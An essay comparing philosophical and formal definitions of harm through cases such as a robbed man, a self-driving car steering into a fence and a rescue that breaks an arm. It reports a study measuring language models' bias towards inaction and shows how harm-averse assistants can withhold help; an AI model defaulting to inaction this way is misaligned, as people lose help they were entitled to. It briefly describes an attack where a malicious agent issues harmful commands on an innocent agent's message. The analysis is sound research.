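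The choice of default action also changes what a harm-averse agent does. Suppose an assistant can give only one present, either a golf club worth 1 to Bob or something worth 1.5 to Carol. If the default is to give nothing, both presents are benefits, and the assistant gives Carol hers whatever its harm aversion λ. If the default is to give Bob the club, giving Carol her present instead harms Bob by 1. That loss is weighted by 1 + λ, so the assistant gives Bob the club whenever λ is above 0.5.

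Alice protects Bob only by changing what Eve does. If we follow the rule of thumb and leave out paths through other agents' actions, we keep Eve at home, as she actually was. Bob would then have had his money even without the club, so Alice's direct benefit is only 0.2. We also couldn't attribute the robbery to a negligent bodyguard, because Eve would rob Bob in the comparison too. The bodyguard's direct harm would be the 0.2 that Bob lost by not having a club. Any measure of how well someone prevents other people's crimes has to include the paths through the criminals' actions.

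Eve is also worse off because Alice gave Bob the club. She would otherwise have had his money, so on the comparative account Alice harmed her. The Richens definition gives the same result if the default is to keep the clubs. If the money is worth 0.8 to Eve and the assistant counts everyone's utility, giving Bob a club scores 1 − 0.8 × (1 + λ). This is negative when λ is above 0.25, so an assistant with even moderate harm aversion would withhold the club and let Eve rob Bob. A default utility does better here. Eve has no reasonable expectation of having Bob's money, so her default is what she owns, and she suffers no harm when the robbery fails.

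### Losing something and missing out on it

The philosopher Matthew Hanser defines harm without either kind of default. Richens and colleagues quote his definition, which starts with gains and losses of basic goods. A person suffers a level-1 harm if he loses some quantity of a good, and receives a level-1 benefit if he gains some. He suffers a level-2 harm if something prevents him from receiving a level-1 benefit. Likewise, he suffers a harm of any higher level if something prevents him from receiving a benefit one level below.

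Eve's robbery is a level-1 harm to Bob if money counts as a basic good. Robin suffered at most a level-2 harm when the Joker persuaded Batman to keep his golf clubs. Unlike the comparative account, the definition distinguishes between losing something and missing out on it.

By natural analogy, a person receives a level-2 benefit when something prevents him from suffering a level-1 harm. On that reading, Alice gives Bob a level-1 benefit because he gains a club, and a level-2 benefit because he is spared the robbery. If Carol had stopped Alice from handing over the club, Bob would have suffered the robbery itself, a level-2 harm from missing the first benefit, and a level-3 harm from missing the second. The levels describe how a harm comes about, not how bad it is, since Bob's money is worth the same to him whether he loses it or Alice saves it.

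Identifying level-1 harms only requires comparing Bob's possessions before and after, but the higher levels reintroduce the counterfactual, because something can prevent Bob from receiving a club only if he would otherwise have received it. It is also unclear whether Alice prevents Bob from receiving a club just by not giving him one. Richens and colleagues object that the account doesn't attribute harm to anybody, so it doesn't distinguish patients killed by a doctor from patients killed by a disease. It plausibly implies that Bob suffered a loss, but we need another theory to determine whether Eve, Alice or both caused it.

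### Omissions that breach a duty

Legal systems often use the duty to act to distinguish the robber from the bystander. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that applies this test when investigating accidents involving groups of robots and software agents. The agents sign every message they send each other, and the system stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter without detection. It then builds a causal model from the record, with a variable for each message. An omission gets a variable only if someone had a duty to act, as when a supervisor should have ordered a machine to halt and didn't.

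If we apply this to the robbery, Eve's act has a variable but Alice's omission doesn't, so Alice can't be a cause of Bob's loss. If Alice is Bob's bodyguard, her omission has a variable and is a cause. The system grades each cause with a formula based on the same notion of actual causation that Beckers and colleagues use:

ρ = 1 / (number of events in the cause + number of facts held fixed)

Bob would have kept his money if Eve hadn't robbed him, and also if his bodyguard had armed him. Neither case requires holding anything else fixed, so Eve and the bodyguard each get a grade of 1. Du and Chen stress that the grades aren't shares of the blame and needn't add up to 1.

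They report four findings separately, following the law of negligence: whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how bad the outcome was. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach was a cause, which protects agents that follow the rules. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a malicious agent issues a harmful command whenever an innocent agent sends a certain message. The innocent message is then a but-for cause with a grade of 1, but its sender isn't culpable because it breached no duty.

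This system might also judge the officer less harshly than the BCH definition does. Before reporting a cause, the system re-runs the incident without it, and drops the cause if the risk doesn't fall. If it re-ran the drowning with a rescue attempt, the first sharpshooter would fire and the soldier would die. The BCH definition avoids this result by holding fixed that the sharpshooter doesn't fire. Du and Chen's model seems to have no variable for that, because the sharpshooter sent no message and had no duty to shoot. The system would then find that the officer breached a duty, if he had one, but that the breach made no difference.

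Richens and colleagues use duty to choose the baseline for measuring harm, whereas Du and Chen use it to decide which omissions count as causes, and measure harm only by how bad the outcome was. Bob therefore suffers the same harm whoever was supposed to protect him. Someone still has to list the duties in advance, which is easier for a factory than for a street. Du and Chen report that their system exactly matched the responsibility they had assigned in test incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. It also blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas the automated judges they compared it with always blamed someone. Du and Chen designed the tests themselves, so these results don't show that courts or victims would agree with the verdicts.

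### When doing nothing changes sides

In the original case, Bob has no protection from Eve if Alice does nothing. Suppose instead that a friend is already taking one of Alice's clubs to Bob, and Alice can call her back. Now Bob will be safe if Alice does nothing. If she calls the friend back, everyone ends up exactly as they did when she kept her clubs in the original case, but the harm to Bob, measured against doing nothing, is 1 instead of 0. If the default is that Alice keeps what is hers, the harm is 0 in both cases.

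This affects any harm-averse agent whose default is to do nothing. Suppose the club is worth c to Alice, and an assistant decides for her, counting her utility and Bob's but not Eve's. If Alice still has the club, giving it away harms her by c and benefits Bob by 1, so the assistant gives it away only if 1 > (1 + λ)c. If the friend is already on her way, calling her back harms Bob by 1 and benefits Alice by c, so the assistant calls her back only if c > 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the assistant does nothing in either situation when c is between 0.5 and 2. An assistant with no harm aversion would compare c with 1 in both situations, so the club would go to whoever valued it more.

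Psychologists call this kind of preference for inaction omission bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models for it by describing each dilemma in two ways. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend is waiting to be told whether to euthanise it, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. If nothing is done, the deer lives in the first version but dies in the second. A model that answers no to both questions is biased towards inaction, and one that answers yes to both is biased towards action. A model that answers yes to one and no to the other favours the same outcome both times.

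Lee and colleagues started with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios from an earlier dataset and had a language model write both versions of each, which produced 657 usable pairs. They also had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and at least one consistently favoured the other. They then tested eight models without giving them a philosophical role.

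| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

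In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased towards inaction. Only Gemini-2.0-Flash chose action both times more often than inaction both times. None of the eight models was among the strongest of 2026, so the table gives little evidence about those.

The average rate of omission bias was about 30%, but only 17% in a random sample of all the scenarios and 12% in a sample of those that Lee and colleagues had rejected. The higher figure therefore applies to dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. Choosing inaction always means answering no, so we can't tell from this score alone whether a model prefers inaction or tends to say no, or why it would prefer inaction. The harm-averse assistant would score as biased in some of these pairs, even though it applies a consistent rule about harm.

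Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing omission bias when questioning a model. Prompts that encouraged the model to consider moral principles before answering yes or no reduced the bias and made its choices more consistent. But a lower rate of omission bias sometimes came with a higher rate of choosing action both times, so they recommend looking at all three rates when judging whether such a prompt works.

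## The car that hits the fence and the thief who strikes first

Alice can protect Bob from a robber by handing Bob a golf club, which doesn't injure him. But sometimes the only way to protect someone from a serious injury is to cause them a smaller one, and definitions of harm differ on whether doing so counts as harming them.

Beckers and colleagues open with an example about a self-driving car. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had recommended that manufacturers, rather than drivers, should be legally responsible when such cars crash. Manufacturers turned this into a standard under which the driver needn't watch the road. If something needs his attention, the car alerts him and gives him ten seconds to take control. If he doesn't react, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops.

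In the example, Bob's car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it in eight seconds, which is too soon to allow ten seconds for Bob to respond to an alert. The software steers into the safety fence, and the crash injures Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says that his car harmed him and that, if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back into his lane without getting hurt.

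### Harm without strict harm

Let C be 1 if there is a stationary car in the way, and F be 1 if the software steers towards the fence. Let FH be 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and CH be 1 if it hits the stationary car. The equations are

F = C

FH = F

CH = C × (1 − FH)

Bob's utility, O, is 0 if his car hits the stationary car, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 1 if it hits neither. In the story, C, F and FH are all 1, CH is 0, and O is 0.5.

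1. For the comparative account, set F to 0 and solve again. The car misses the fence and hits the stationary car, so O is 0. Bob would have been worse off, so steering did him no harm and in fact benefited him.
2. For the BCH definition, let the default utility be 1, for no injury. Bob's 0.5 is below it, so the first condition, H1, holds.
3. Set F to 0 again, but hold CH at its actual value of 0. The car now hits nothing and O is 1. Steering is therefore an actual cause of Bob having a minor injury rather than none, and H2 holds.
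4. H3 depends on what would really have happened if the car hadn't steered. Bob would have had 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails.

Steering therefore harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. The finding of harm depends on the default. If the manufacturer could show that 0.5 was the most anyone in Bob's position should expect, H1 would fail and steering would not count as harming him.

Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an event causes harm but not strict harm, the alternative would have caused strict harm. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that hitting the fence was justified. It also follows that both of the car's options harm him, so a rule against causing harm would forbid both. A rule against causing strict harm would forbid only hitting the stationary car.

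Their formula for the size of a harm has no counterpart to H3, so it loses the distinction. For steering, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because Bob would have been uninjured if the car had not hit the fence and CH had stayed at 0. For not steering, it also gives 0.5, because Bob would have had a utility of 0 and steering could have given him at most 0.5. An agent that minimises this quantity therefore has no reason to prefer the fence. If hitting the fence had a utility of 0.4, the harm would be 0.6 for steering and 0.4 for not steering, so the agent would drive into the stationary car.

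### Alerting Bob

Bob complains that the car didn't alert him, so F needs a third value, 2, for the car alerting him. If Bob is right about his driving, O is 1 when F is 2. Steering rather than alerting him is then a but-for cause of his injury, and H3 holds because alerting him would have been better, so the car strictly harmed him. If the manufacturer is right that he would have reacted too late, alerting him leads to the same collision as doing nothing, and steering is again a harm but not a strict one.

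Beckers and colleagues trace this dispute to the set of options for F, but it involves two separate disagreements. Whether Bob could have reacted in eight seconds is a factual question that tests on drivers would help to answer. It is less clear whether alerting him counts as an option if the manufacturer has restricted the software to steering or doing nothing. If F covers only what the software can do, a manufacturer could avoid strictly harming drivers by leaving out the alert. To prevent this, one would have to give the manufacturer's design decision its own variable and assess whether that decision harmed Bob.

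The Richens definition raises a similar question about the default action. If the default is not to steer, the total harm is 0 and the total benefit is 0.5. To calculate the direct harm, we block the path from FH to CH. The car then hits nothing in the comparison, so the direct harm is 0.5.

Now suppose that the default is to alert Bob, and that he would avoid both collisions with probability p. Steering has an expected harm of 0.5p and an expected benefit of 0.5(1 − p). An agent with harm aversion λ steers only if

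p < 1 / (2 + λ)

With no harm aversion, the car steers if Bob's chance of avoiding an injury is below one half. With the harm aversion λ set to 8, it steers only if his chance is below one in ten. It would therefore hand control to Bob if he had a 15% chance of escaping unhurt and an 85% chance of the worst outcome, although steering would have left him with only a minor injury. If the default is not to steer, neither steering nor alerting Bob can harm him, and the threshold stays at one half whatever λ is.

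The fence is also a problem for the objective that rewarded neither the thief who gets in first nor the fielder who pushes in front of another. That objective rewards total benefit and penalises direct harm, so steering into the fence scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as hitting the stationary car. Any extra weight on harm makes steering the worse choice.

### One model for two stories

Richens and colleagues use two other stories to show why they need both total and direct harm.

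In the first, Bob has $2 and the thief Alice is stalking him in a marketplace. She notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is stalking him too, so she moves first and steals $1. Eve would have taken $2, but she can't rob him once somebody else has, perhaps because he notices and calls the police.

In the second, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her. She can see Bob but not Eve, and she shoots him before the torture begins, so he dies painlessly.

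Let E be 1 if Eve is present and A be 1 if Alice acts. Let AB be 1 if Alice's action succeeds, and EB be 1 if Eve carries out hers. Bob's outcome, Y, is 2 if nobody robs or kills him, 1 after Alice's action and 0 after Eve's. The equations for both stories are

A = E

AB = A

EB = E × (1 − AB)

Y = AB + 2 × (1 − AB) × (1 − EB)

These are also the equations for the car and the fence, with different names and utilities twice as large. The definitions therefore can't distinguish between any of the three stories.

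| | What happened | Alice doesn't act, all paths counted | Alice doesn't act, Eve held as she was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief: Bob has | $1 | $0 | $2 |
| Marksman: Bob | dies painlessly | dies by torture | lives |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm by Alice | – | 0 (total) | 1 (direct) |

In both stories, Alice harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him under the BCH definition, with the best outcome as the default. Intuitively, though, the thief harmed Bob. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have the opposite intuition about the marksman, and hold in *Causal Accounts of Harming* (2022) that someone in her position does no harm.

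A one-cent difference in what Eve would have stolen can also change whether Alice's theft is a strict harm. If Eve had planned to take exactly $1, Bob would have ended up equally badly off either way, and the theft would be a strict harm because H3 allows ties. If Eve had planned to take $1.01, it would not be. In both cases, the Richens figures for Alice are a total harm of 0 and a direct harm of 1.

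The marksman example also shows how badly the BCH formula for the size of a harm can go wrong. A painless death is probably much closer to death by torture than to survival. If death by torture has a utility of 0, a painless death 0.1 and survival 1, the formula gives a harm of 0.9 for shooting Bob and 0.1 for leaving him to Eve.

### Did Alice harm Bob?

Richens and colleagues conclude that this question has no unambiguous answer, because it could be about how harmful Alice's action was in itself or about its overall effect on Bob, including what it prevented. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* also tries to fit the several senses of harm into one scheme, by making harm relative to a contrast. On a scheme like that, Alice leaves Bob worse off than if nobody had robbed him, but better off than if Eve had.

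Both figures are useful, but people who hear the stories say that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman didn't. The rule of thumb about leaving out paths through other agents' actions gives a harm of 1 in each story, so it can't explain the difference. Richens and colleagues explain it by Alice's reason for acting. The marksman fired precisely because this would stop Eve from torturing Bob, so they consider total harm the morally relevant measure in that case. For the thief they use direct harm.

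Neither formula can reflect Alice's reason for acting. The thief was stalking Bob before she noticed Eve and would presumably have robbed him anyway, so A = 1 describes her better than A = E. The marksman fires only because Eve is there, so A = E is right for her. The models of the two stories therefore differ only in the equation for Alice's own action, which both definitions discard when they set A to an alternative value.

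The reason for the shot has to come from outside the model, and it's doubtful that it belongs in a judgment of harm. Suppose a second marksman hates Bob, knows nothing about Eve and fires the same shot. Bob dies the same death and escapes the same torture. If the reason determines which measure is relevant, the second marksman harmed him and the first didn't. Hanna's point about the falling and the pushed boulder suggests that the motive affects only how much we blame the person responsible. Richens and colleagues could reply that each of the two figures is the same for both marksmen, and that the motive only affects which figure people are interested in. That is consistent, but then their definition doesn't predict the intuitive verdict until somebody has judged Alice's motives.

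The two stories also differ in what else Alice could have done. As the thief, she could have warned Bob about Eve, which might have left him with $2. If warning him is the default action, the total harm of her theft is 1, and if warning him is one of her options, the theft is a strict harm under the BCH definition. As the marksman, she has no such option because she is too far away to stop Eve.

One could tell the two explanations apart by changing the marksman's options but not her motive. Suppose she knows a rescue party will reach Bob before the torture begins, but shoots him anyway to spare him the fear of waiting. She is still trying to protect him from something worse. Most people would probably say she harmed him, which suggests that the available options explain at least part of the difference.

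### Moving the threat or moving the victim

To support their two measures, Richens and colleagues cite psychological research and write that people are more likely to attribute harm to an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect. The study they cite, Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, was about a different question, whether somebody should act to save a larger number of people at the expense of a smaller number. The people who would be hurt were not the people who would be saved.

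The experiments, published in 2007, tested whether it matters if the intervention moves the threat or the victims. In the first, each student read four dilemmas, either all in the version that moves the threat or all in the version that targets the victims.

| Danger | Acting on the threat | Acting on the victims |
|---|---|---|
| A train is about to hit a bus with 10 passengers | Redirect the train towards a bus with 2 | Push a bus with 2 onto the track in place of the other |
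| A bomb is about to kill 9 restaurant guests | Throw the bomb onto the patio, killing 1 guest | Throw 1 guest onto the bomb |
| A virus is about to paralyse 4 patients | Redirect it into a room with 1 patient | Take bone marrow from 1 patient, which paralyses him |
| A torpedo is about to hit a boat with 6 soldiers | Destroy it remotely, sinking a submarine with 3 | Order 3 soldiers to divert it towards their own boat |

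Waldmann and Dieterich analysed the answers of 56 students at the University of Göttingen, who rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes), whether the person should act. In all four dilemmas, the students tended to recommend acting on the threat and advise against acting on the victims. The difference was large, at about 1.7 standard deviations.

The victims in the right-hand column are a means of saving the others, whereas those in the middle column are hurt only as a side effect. The second experiment separated this difference from the point of intervention. In it, 123 students each read one of three versions of the train dilemma. In the new version, the side track looped back to the main track, so redirecting the train saved the 10 passengers only because the bus with 2 passengers stopped the train.

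| Version | Students | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the train, 2 people hurt as a side effect | 41 | 4.85 |
| Redirect the train, 2 people hurt as a means | 42 | 4.74 |
| Push the bus with 2 people onto the track | 40 | 3.73 |

The first two ratings did not differ significantly, but both were significantly higher than the third. This goes against the distinction between direct harm and side effects that Richens and colleagues draw from the study. Another group of psychologists had found an intermediate rating for the looped track. Waldmann and Dieterich suggest this was because that study's instructions described the victim as a heavy object that would slow the trolley, which made his death more vivid.

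They explain their results by what they call intervention myopia. People compare what happens to whatever is moved with and without the intervention, and give less weight to everyone else. When a train is redirected, its two paths lead to ten victims or two, so people consider all the victims. When a bus with two passengers is moved, people think about those two and tend to neglect the other ten.

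If we consider only Bob, the case of the car and the fence has no neglected victims of this kind, because both of his possible injuries lie on his own path. If the explanation is right, people should have no special reluctance to steer him into the fence. The explanation also can't show why people judge the thief and the marksman differently, since in both stories Alice acts on Bob and he is the only person at risk.

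### Which alternative to compare with

Carlson and colleagues use cases with several alternatives to criticise causal accounts of harm. One such account holds that an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs without which she would have been better off. In the philosopher Thomas Bontly's contrastive version, an event harms a person if that event rather than some other event causes one state of affairs rather than another, and she is worse off in the first. Beckers and colleagues describe their definition as quite close to Bontly's, with outcomes instead of states of affairs and an added default utility.

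Beckers and colleagues say that one of the cases, Many Threats, is essentially the same as the car and the fence. Carlson and colleagues hold that it involves no harm. The account without contrasts implies that it does, because the event causes an injury and the person would have been better off uninjured. Carlson and colleagues say that Bontly's version does not imply this, because the case involves no contrastive causation. Beckers and colleagues reply that this can't be checked, since Carlson and colleagues never define causation. Under Beckers and colleagues' own definition, steering rather than not steering does cause Bob to have a minor injury rather than none. They accept that this is a harm, but use H3 to deny that it is a strict harm.

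The disagreement arises because the alternative would also have led to an injury. Actual causation still allows a comparison with no injury, as it must to count Batman's heart attack as a cause of his death. The comparative account doesn't allow that comparison, so it gives the same result as Carlson and colleagues in the fence case.

In Tear Gas, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could have left Batman alone. He clearly harmed Batman, yet a version of the comparative account that considers only what he would otherwise have done implies that he didn't. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by considering every alternative, so the option of leaving Batman alone is enough to make the spraying a strict harm. The same rule doesn't make the car's steering a strict harm unless alerting Bob would have worked, because if it wouldn't have,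 the car had no option comparable to leaving him alone. Since the definition considers every alternative, only the default utility prevents Batman's keeping the golf clubs from counting as a harm.

The third case, Pills, involves a comparison with an outcome better than any the act's alternatives could bring about. Barney has a painful disease. He can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He believes that A alone will cure him completely and that both together will cure him only partly, so he takes A and skips B. In fact, A alone cures him only partly, and both together would have cured him completely. If he hadn't taken A, nothing he did later would have helped.

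Let A and B be 1 if he takes the corresponding pill, and let O be 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for none. Beckers and colleagues assume that he would consider B only if he hadn't taken A, so

B = 1 − A

O = A × (1 + B)

Carlson and colleagues say that taking pill A didn't harm Barney, and Beckers and colleagues agree. But A caused the partial cure, and Barney would have been better off with a complete one, so the account without contrasts implies that A harmed him. Carlson and colleagues think Bontly's version has the same problem, because they take the nearest alternative to a partial cure to be the case where he takes both pills. Beckers and colleagues instead compare taking A with not taking it. Not taking A gives an outcome of 0, whether or not B is held at its actual value, so taking it does no harm. With a complete cure as the default, the same definition implies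 that skipping pill B on Tuesday strictly harms Barney, because taking it would have cured him.

This is also why they don't define harm simply as causing an outcome below the default. Some operations can give only temporary relief from a disease. The default is still for the patient to be alive and healthy, but it would be wrong to say that a successful operation harmed him when no better result was possible.

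### Questions and relevant alternatives

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, the philosopher Aaron Thieme gives the name "omnism" to the assumption that every act should be compared directly with not doing it. He keeps the comparison but applies it only to a relevant set of alternatives.

In his main example, Arya has a painful disease and can take exactly one of three drugs. Drug A, which is red, would cure her. Drug B, which is blue, would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living. Drug C, also blue, would leave her even worse off. Arya doesn't know the drugs' effects and takes B because she likes blue. If she hadn't taken B, she would have taken C.

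On the comparative account, taking B benefits Arya. If an act benefits someone, she seems to have sufficient reason to do it for her own sake. But Arya can't have sufficient reason to choose a life not worth living when a good life is available. Carlson's dartboards raise the same problem, and he tentatively concluded that a contrastive version of the account wouldn't help much.

Thieme suggests that we should first compare Arya's taking a blue drug with her taking the red one. Taking a blue drug left her much worse off, so it harmed her. He treats a case like Tear Gas the same way. Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career, but she would otherwise have shot him dead. Jack is better off than if she had shot him, but Thieme compares attacking him with not attacking him, and by that comparison the attack harmed him.

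Descriptions that cover several acts can also mislead. If we describe what Arya did as "taking A or B", the only alternative is C, which is worse than what happened. If the most beneficial act is the one that leaves her better off than any alternative would, then "taking A or B" is the most beneficial act, even though it led to a life not worth living. So the method needs a principle for choosing the set. For Thieme, a set is relevant if its members bear directly on the question the situation raises.

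The proposal has some intuitive support, but his argument for rejecting omnism starts from verdicts about the cases. If we choose "attacking" over "punching" because we already think that Jill harmed Jack, the choice can't be a reason to think so. The account therefore works only if we can identify the question without first deciding who was harmed.

On this approach, whether the car harmed Bob could depend on whether a crash was avoidable. Thieme calls an act forced if the agent has no alternative to it, and he excludes forced acts from the comparison. If alerting Bob was useless, crashing was forced, so we compare hitting the fence with hitting the stationary car and find that steering benefited him. If alerting him would have worked, the software had an alternative to crashing, so we could compare crashing with not crashing and find that the crash harmed him.

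The thief is harder to handle this way. Jill herself would have fired the shot, so grouping her possible acts as "attacking" removes the threat to Jack from the comparison. But if Alice had left Bob alone, Eve would have taken both of his dollars. Even if we group all of Alice's ways of robbing him, her robbery still benefits him unless we consider what the two thieves do together. Thieme limits his account to the acts of one agent and leaves a unified treatment of individual acts, collective acts and events as an eventual goal.

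## The rescuer who breaks an arm

The car that steers into a fence and the marksman who fires first both injure Bob to spare him something worse. Feinberg discussed a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from the water. Feinberg thought the break wasn't genuinely harmful, because the benefit of being rescued outweighed it. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he applied the example to lawsuits over being born, where holding parents or doctors liable for the burdens of a child's life would be like holding the rescuer liable for the arm.

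The philosopher Seana Shiffrin takes the opposite view in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), arguing that an injury inflicted for a good reason is still a harm. In Beckers and colleagues' retelling of her rescue case, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking it. Shiffrin holds that Veronica harmed Betty, although Betty can't reasonably demand compensation from her.

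### Causing a bad state

The simplest definition that supports this verdict is in Elizabeth Harman's *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009). Harman holds that one person harms another if she causes him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. More generally, she harms him if she causes him to be in a bad state, which Harman is willing to define as a state worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of his species. Philosophers call this kind of account non-comparative because it ignores how the person would otherwise have fared. Veronica broke Betty's arm, so she harmed her, regardless of what would have happened to Betty in the river.

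Harman accepts that a surgeon who performs a life-saving operation harms the patient too. The surgeon acts permissibly because he prevents a greater harm than he causes, and Harman thinks this explains why surgery is a last resort. She holds that there is always a strong moral reason against harming someone. Preventing a worse harm to the same person can justify it, but giving that person benefits that outweigh the harm is not enough. Shiffrin draws a similar distinction. One of her examples of an unjustifiable act is breaking a healthy patient's arm in surgery, without consent, to give the patient a great benefit.

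The non-identity problem gives Harman a reason to ignore what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a woman has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be blind. If she waits three months, she will have a child who can see. Most people think she should wait, and that conceiving now would harm the child. But waiting would produce a different child, so the blind child is no worse off than he would have been. Harman's solution starts from the claim that the woman harms the child because she causes his blindness. An account that counts the blindness as a harm for this reason also has to count Betty's broken arm as one.

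Shiffrin also appeals to how people should respond to an injury. If a surgeon rightly amputates a leg, the missing leg still gives people strong reasons to provide pain relief and a prosthesis, and the surgeon needed the kind of justification that harm requires. Betty's arm needs a splint, just as it would if a mugger had broken it. Defenders of the comparative account can explain why Betty should get a splint, since she will be better off with it. They have more trouble explaining why breaking her arm needed a justification if it didn't harm her.

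Compensation is a separate matter. Shiffrin thinks that a patient given harmful surgery for her benefit, without her consent, could demand compensation even if she ends up glad of it, but that Betty could not. *Compensating beneficiaries*, a paper about military rescues, disputes the second claim. It argues that people injured as a side effect of a justified rescue may have a claim to compensation even if they owe their lives to it.

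### Worse off but not badly off

Non-comparative accounts have trouble with people who lose something but still have plenty, like the lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. Michael Rabenberg (2015), in another article called *Harm*, makes the same objection with a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars and a genius whose brain injury leaves him with average intelligence. Neither is in a bad state, but Rabenberg thinks both have suffered harm. Shiffrin denies that the billionaire has.

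Shiffrin points out that a single threshold for overall welfare fails, since a billionaire with a broken leg may still be far above it. One could instead set a separate threshold for each person and each component of well-being, so that the genius's threshold for intelligence is higher than other people's. But if his threshold is wherever he was before the injury, the account is no longer non-comparative. Shiffrin objects to Harman's standard of health on different grounds, arguing that many harms don't affect health and that the standard doesn't capture what is harmful about rape.

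The opposite problem arises when somebody improves a bad state without making it good. If a doctor raises a patient from very poor health to fairly poor health, the patient is still in a bad state, but it would be odd to say the doctor harmed her. Harman replies that the doctor didn't cause that state, but only kept the patient out of a worse one. Rabenberg answers with a case in which a magician replaces your torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts when you raise it. The magician caused this new bad state, so Harman's account implies that he harmed you, which Rabenberg finds implausible. He concludes that we need to know how a state came about as well as whether it is good or bad.

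Shiffrin's own definition avoids the standard of health. Rabenberg quotes her as defining a harm as a condition so antithetical or foreign to a person that there is a "substantial clash" or "severe gulf" between it and her will. Most people with a broken arm are in such a condition. But he points out that mice can suffer harm, though they probably have no will, and so can a man so depressed that he has no wishes. He also imagines someone who breaks an unconscious person's arm and repairs it before she wakes. One could reply that she would have objected if awake, but this reply doesn't cover the depressed man.

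Beckers and colleagues object that definitions of this type use the word "cause" without defining it formally. Harman does say that every but-for cause is a cause, though she accepts that there are others. This makes the rescue a cause of Betty's broken arm, but also of much else. Even if Veronica had pulled Betty out unhurt, Betty's toothache ten years later would still depend on the rescue, so Veronica would have harmed her by causing it. Harman accepts a parallel conclusion about having children, that the parents' decision causes all the bad parts of the child's life. Saving Betty's life easily justifies a toothache, but if every rescue harms the person saved, the broken arm no longer distinguishes this rescue from one without injury.

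### The rescue and the fracture

The comparative account seems to imply that Veronica did Betty no harm, since Betty would otherwise have drowned. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) lists the difficulty of seeing how we could harm someone while benefiting her among five serious objections to the account. His general answer is that comparisons with what would have happened depend on context, as counterfactual statements usually do. Beckers and colleagues quote his remark about the rescue that "it seems possible to rescue someone from drowning without breaking her arm". We compare what Veronica did with Betty drowning if we are asking whether she should have gone in, and with a gentler pull if we are asking about the way she pulled.

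The account is also about events, and the rescue and the fracture are different events. Betty would have died without the rescue. On the most natural reading, she would have been on the bank with a sound arm if the fracture hadn't happened, because her bone might have held under the same pull. So the account implies that the fracture harmed her and the rescue didn't. This result holds even if Veronica could not have pulled more gently, but only because the fracture was an accident. If breaking the arm had been the only way to free Betty from a submerged branch, she would have drowned without the fracture, and the account would imply that the fracture did her no harm.

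The other way to reconcile the two verdicts is to separate overall harm from harm in one respect. Betty is better off overall, but her arm is worse off. Feinberg's claim that the break wasn't genuinely harmful is then about her overall condition, and Shiffrin's is about her arm. They still disagree about whether the broken arm counts as a harm and whether inflicting it needs its own justification.

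The second kind of harm is harder than it looks to define as a comparison with what would have happened. Zhou reads the comparative account as saying that an event harms someone in some respect if she would have been better off in that respect without it. But if Veronica hadn't pulled, Betty would have died, and it is doubtful that a dead woman is better off with respect to her arm. Comparing total pain doesn't help, because almost anyone who survives has more pain than if she had died, so the toothache would count as a harm again.

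In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defends an account of suffering harm that combines comparative and non-comparative accounts. Either part easily counts Betty's broken arm as a harm, provided that the comparative part compares it with a sound arm. Only the comparative part explains why the billionaire is harmed, and only the non-comparative part explains why the blind child is.

### Which rescues the model contains

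Beckers and colleagues start with Veronica's options. Let P be 0 if she leaves Betty in the river and 1 if she pulls her out and breaks her arm. Let Betty's utility be 0 if she drowns and, say, 0.9 if she survives with a broken arm. With nothing else in the model, no outcome is better than the actual one, so condition H2 of the BCH definition fails and Veronica did no harm, whatever the default utility.

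Now let P also take the value 2, for a rescue that spares the arm and gives Betty a utility of 1. If Veronica had chosen it, Betty would have been unhurt, so Veronica's way of pulling is a but-for cause of the worse outcome, and H2 holds. Whether she harmed Betty then depends on H1, which requires Betty's utility of 0.9 to be below the default. Veronica harmed Betty by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the default is to be unhurt, but didn't harm her if the default is to drown.

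Beckers and colleagues find the second default quite defensible, because presumably all that matters to Betty is getting out alive in any way possible. That reason fits a default of 0.9 better than one of 0. If the default is drowning, no outcome is below it, so nobody can harm Betty. Veronica would do no harm even if she stood on the bank with a rope and let Betty drown. With a default of 0.9, the broken arm still isn't a harm, but leaving Betty to drown is.

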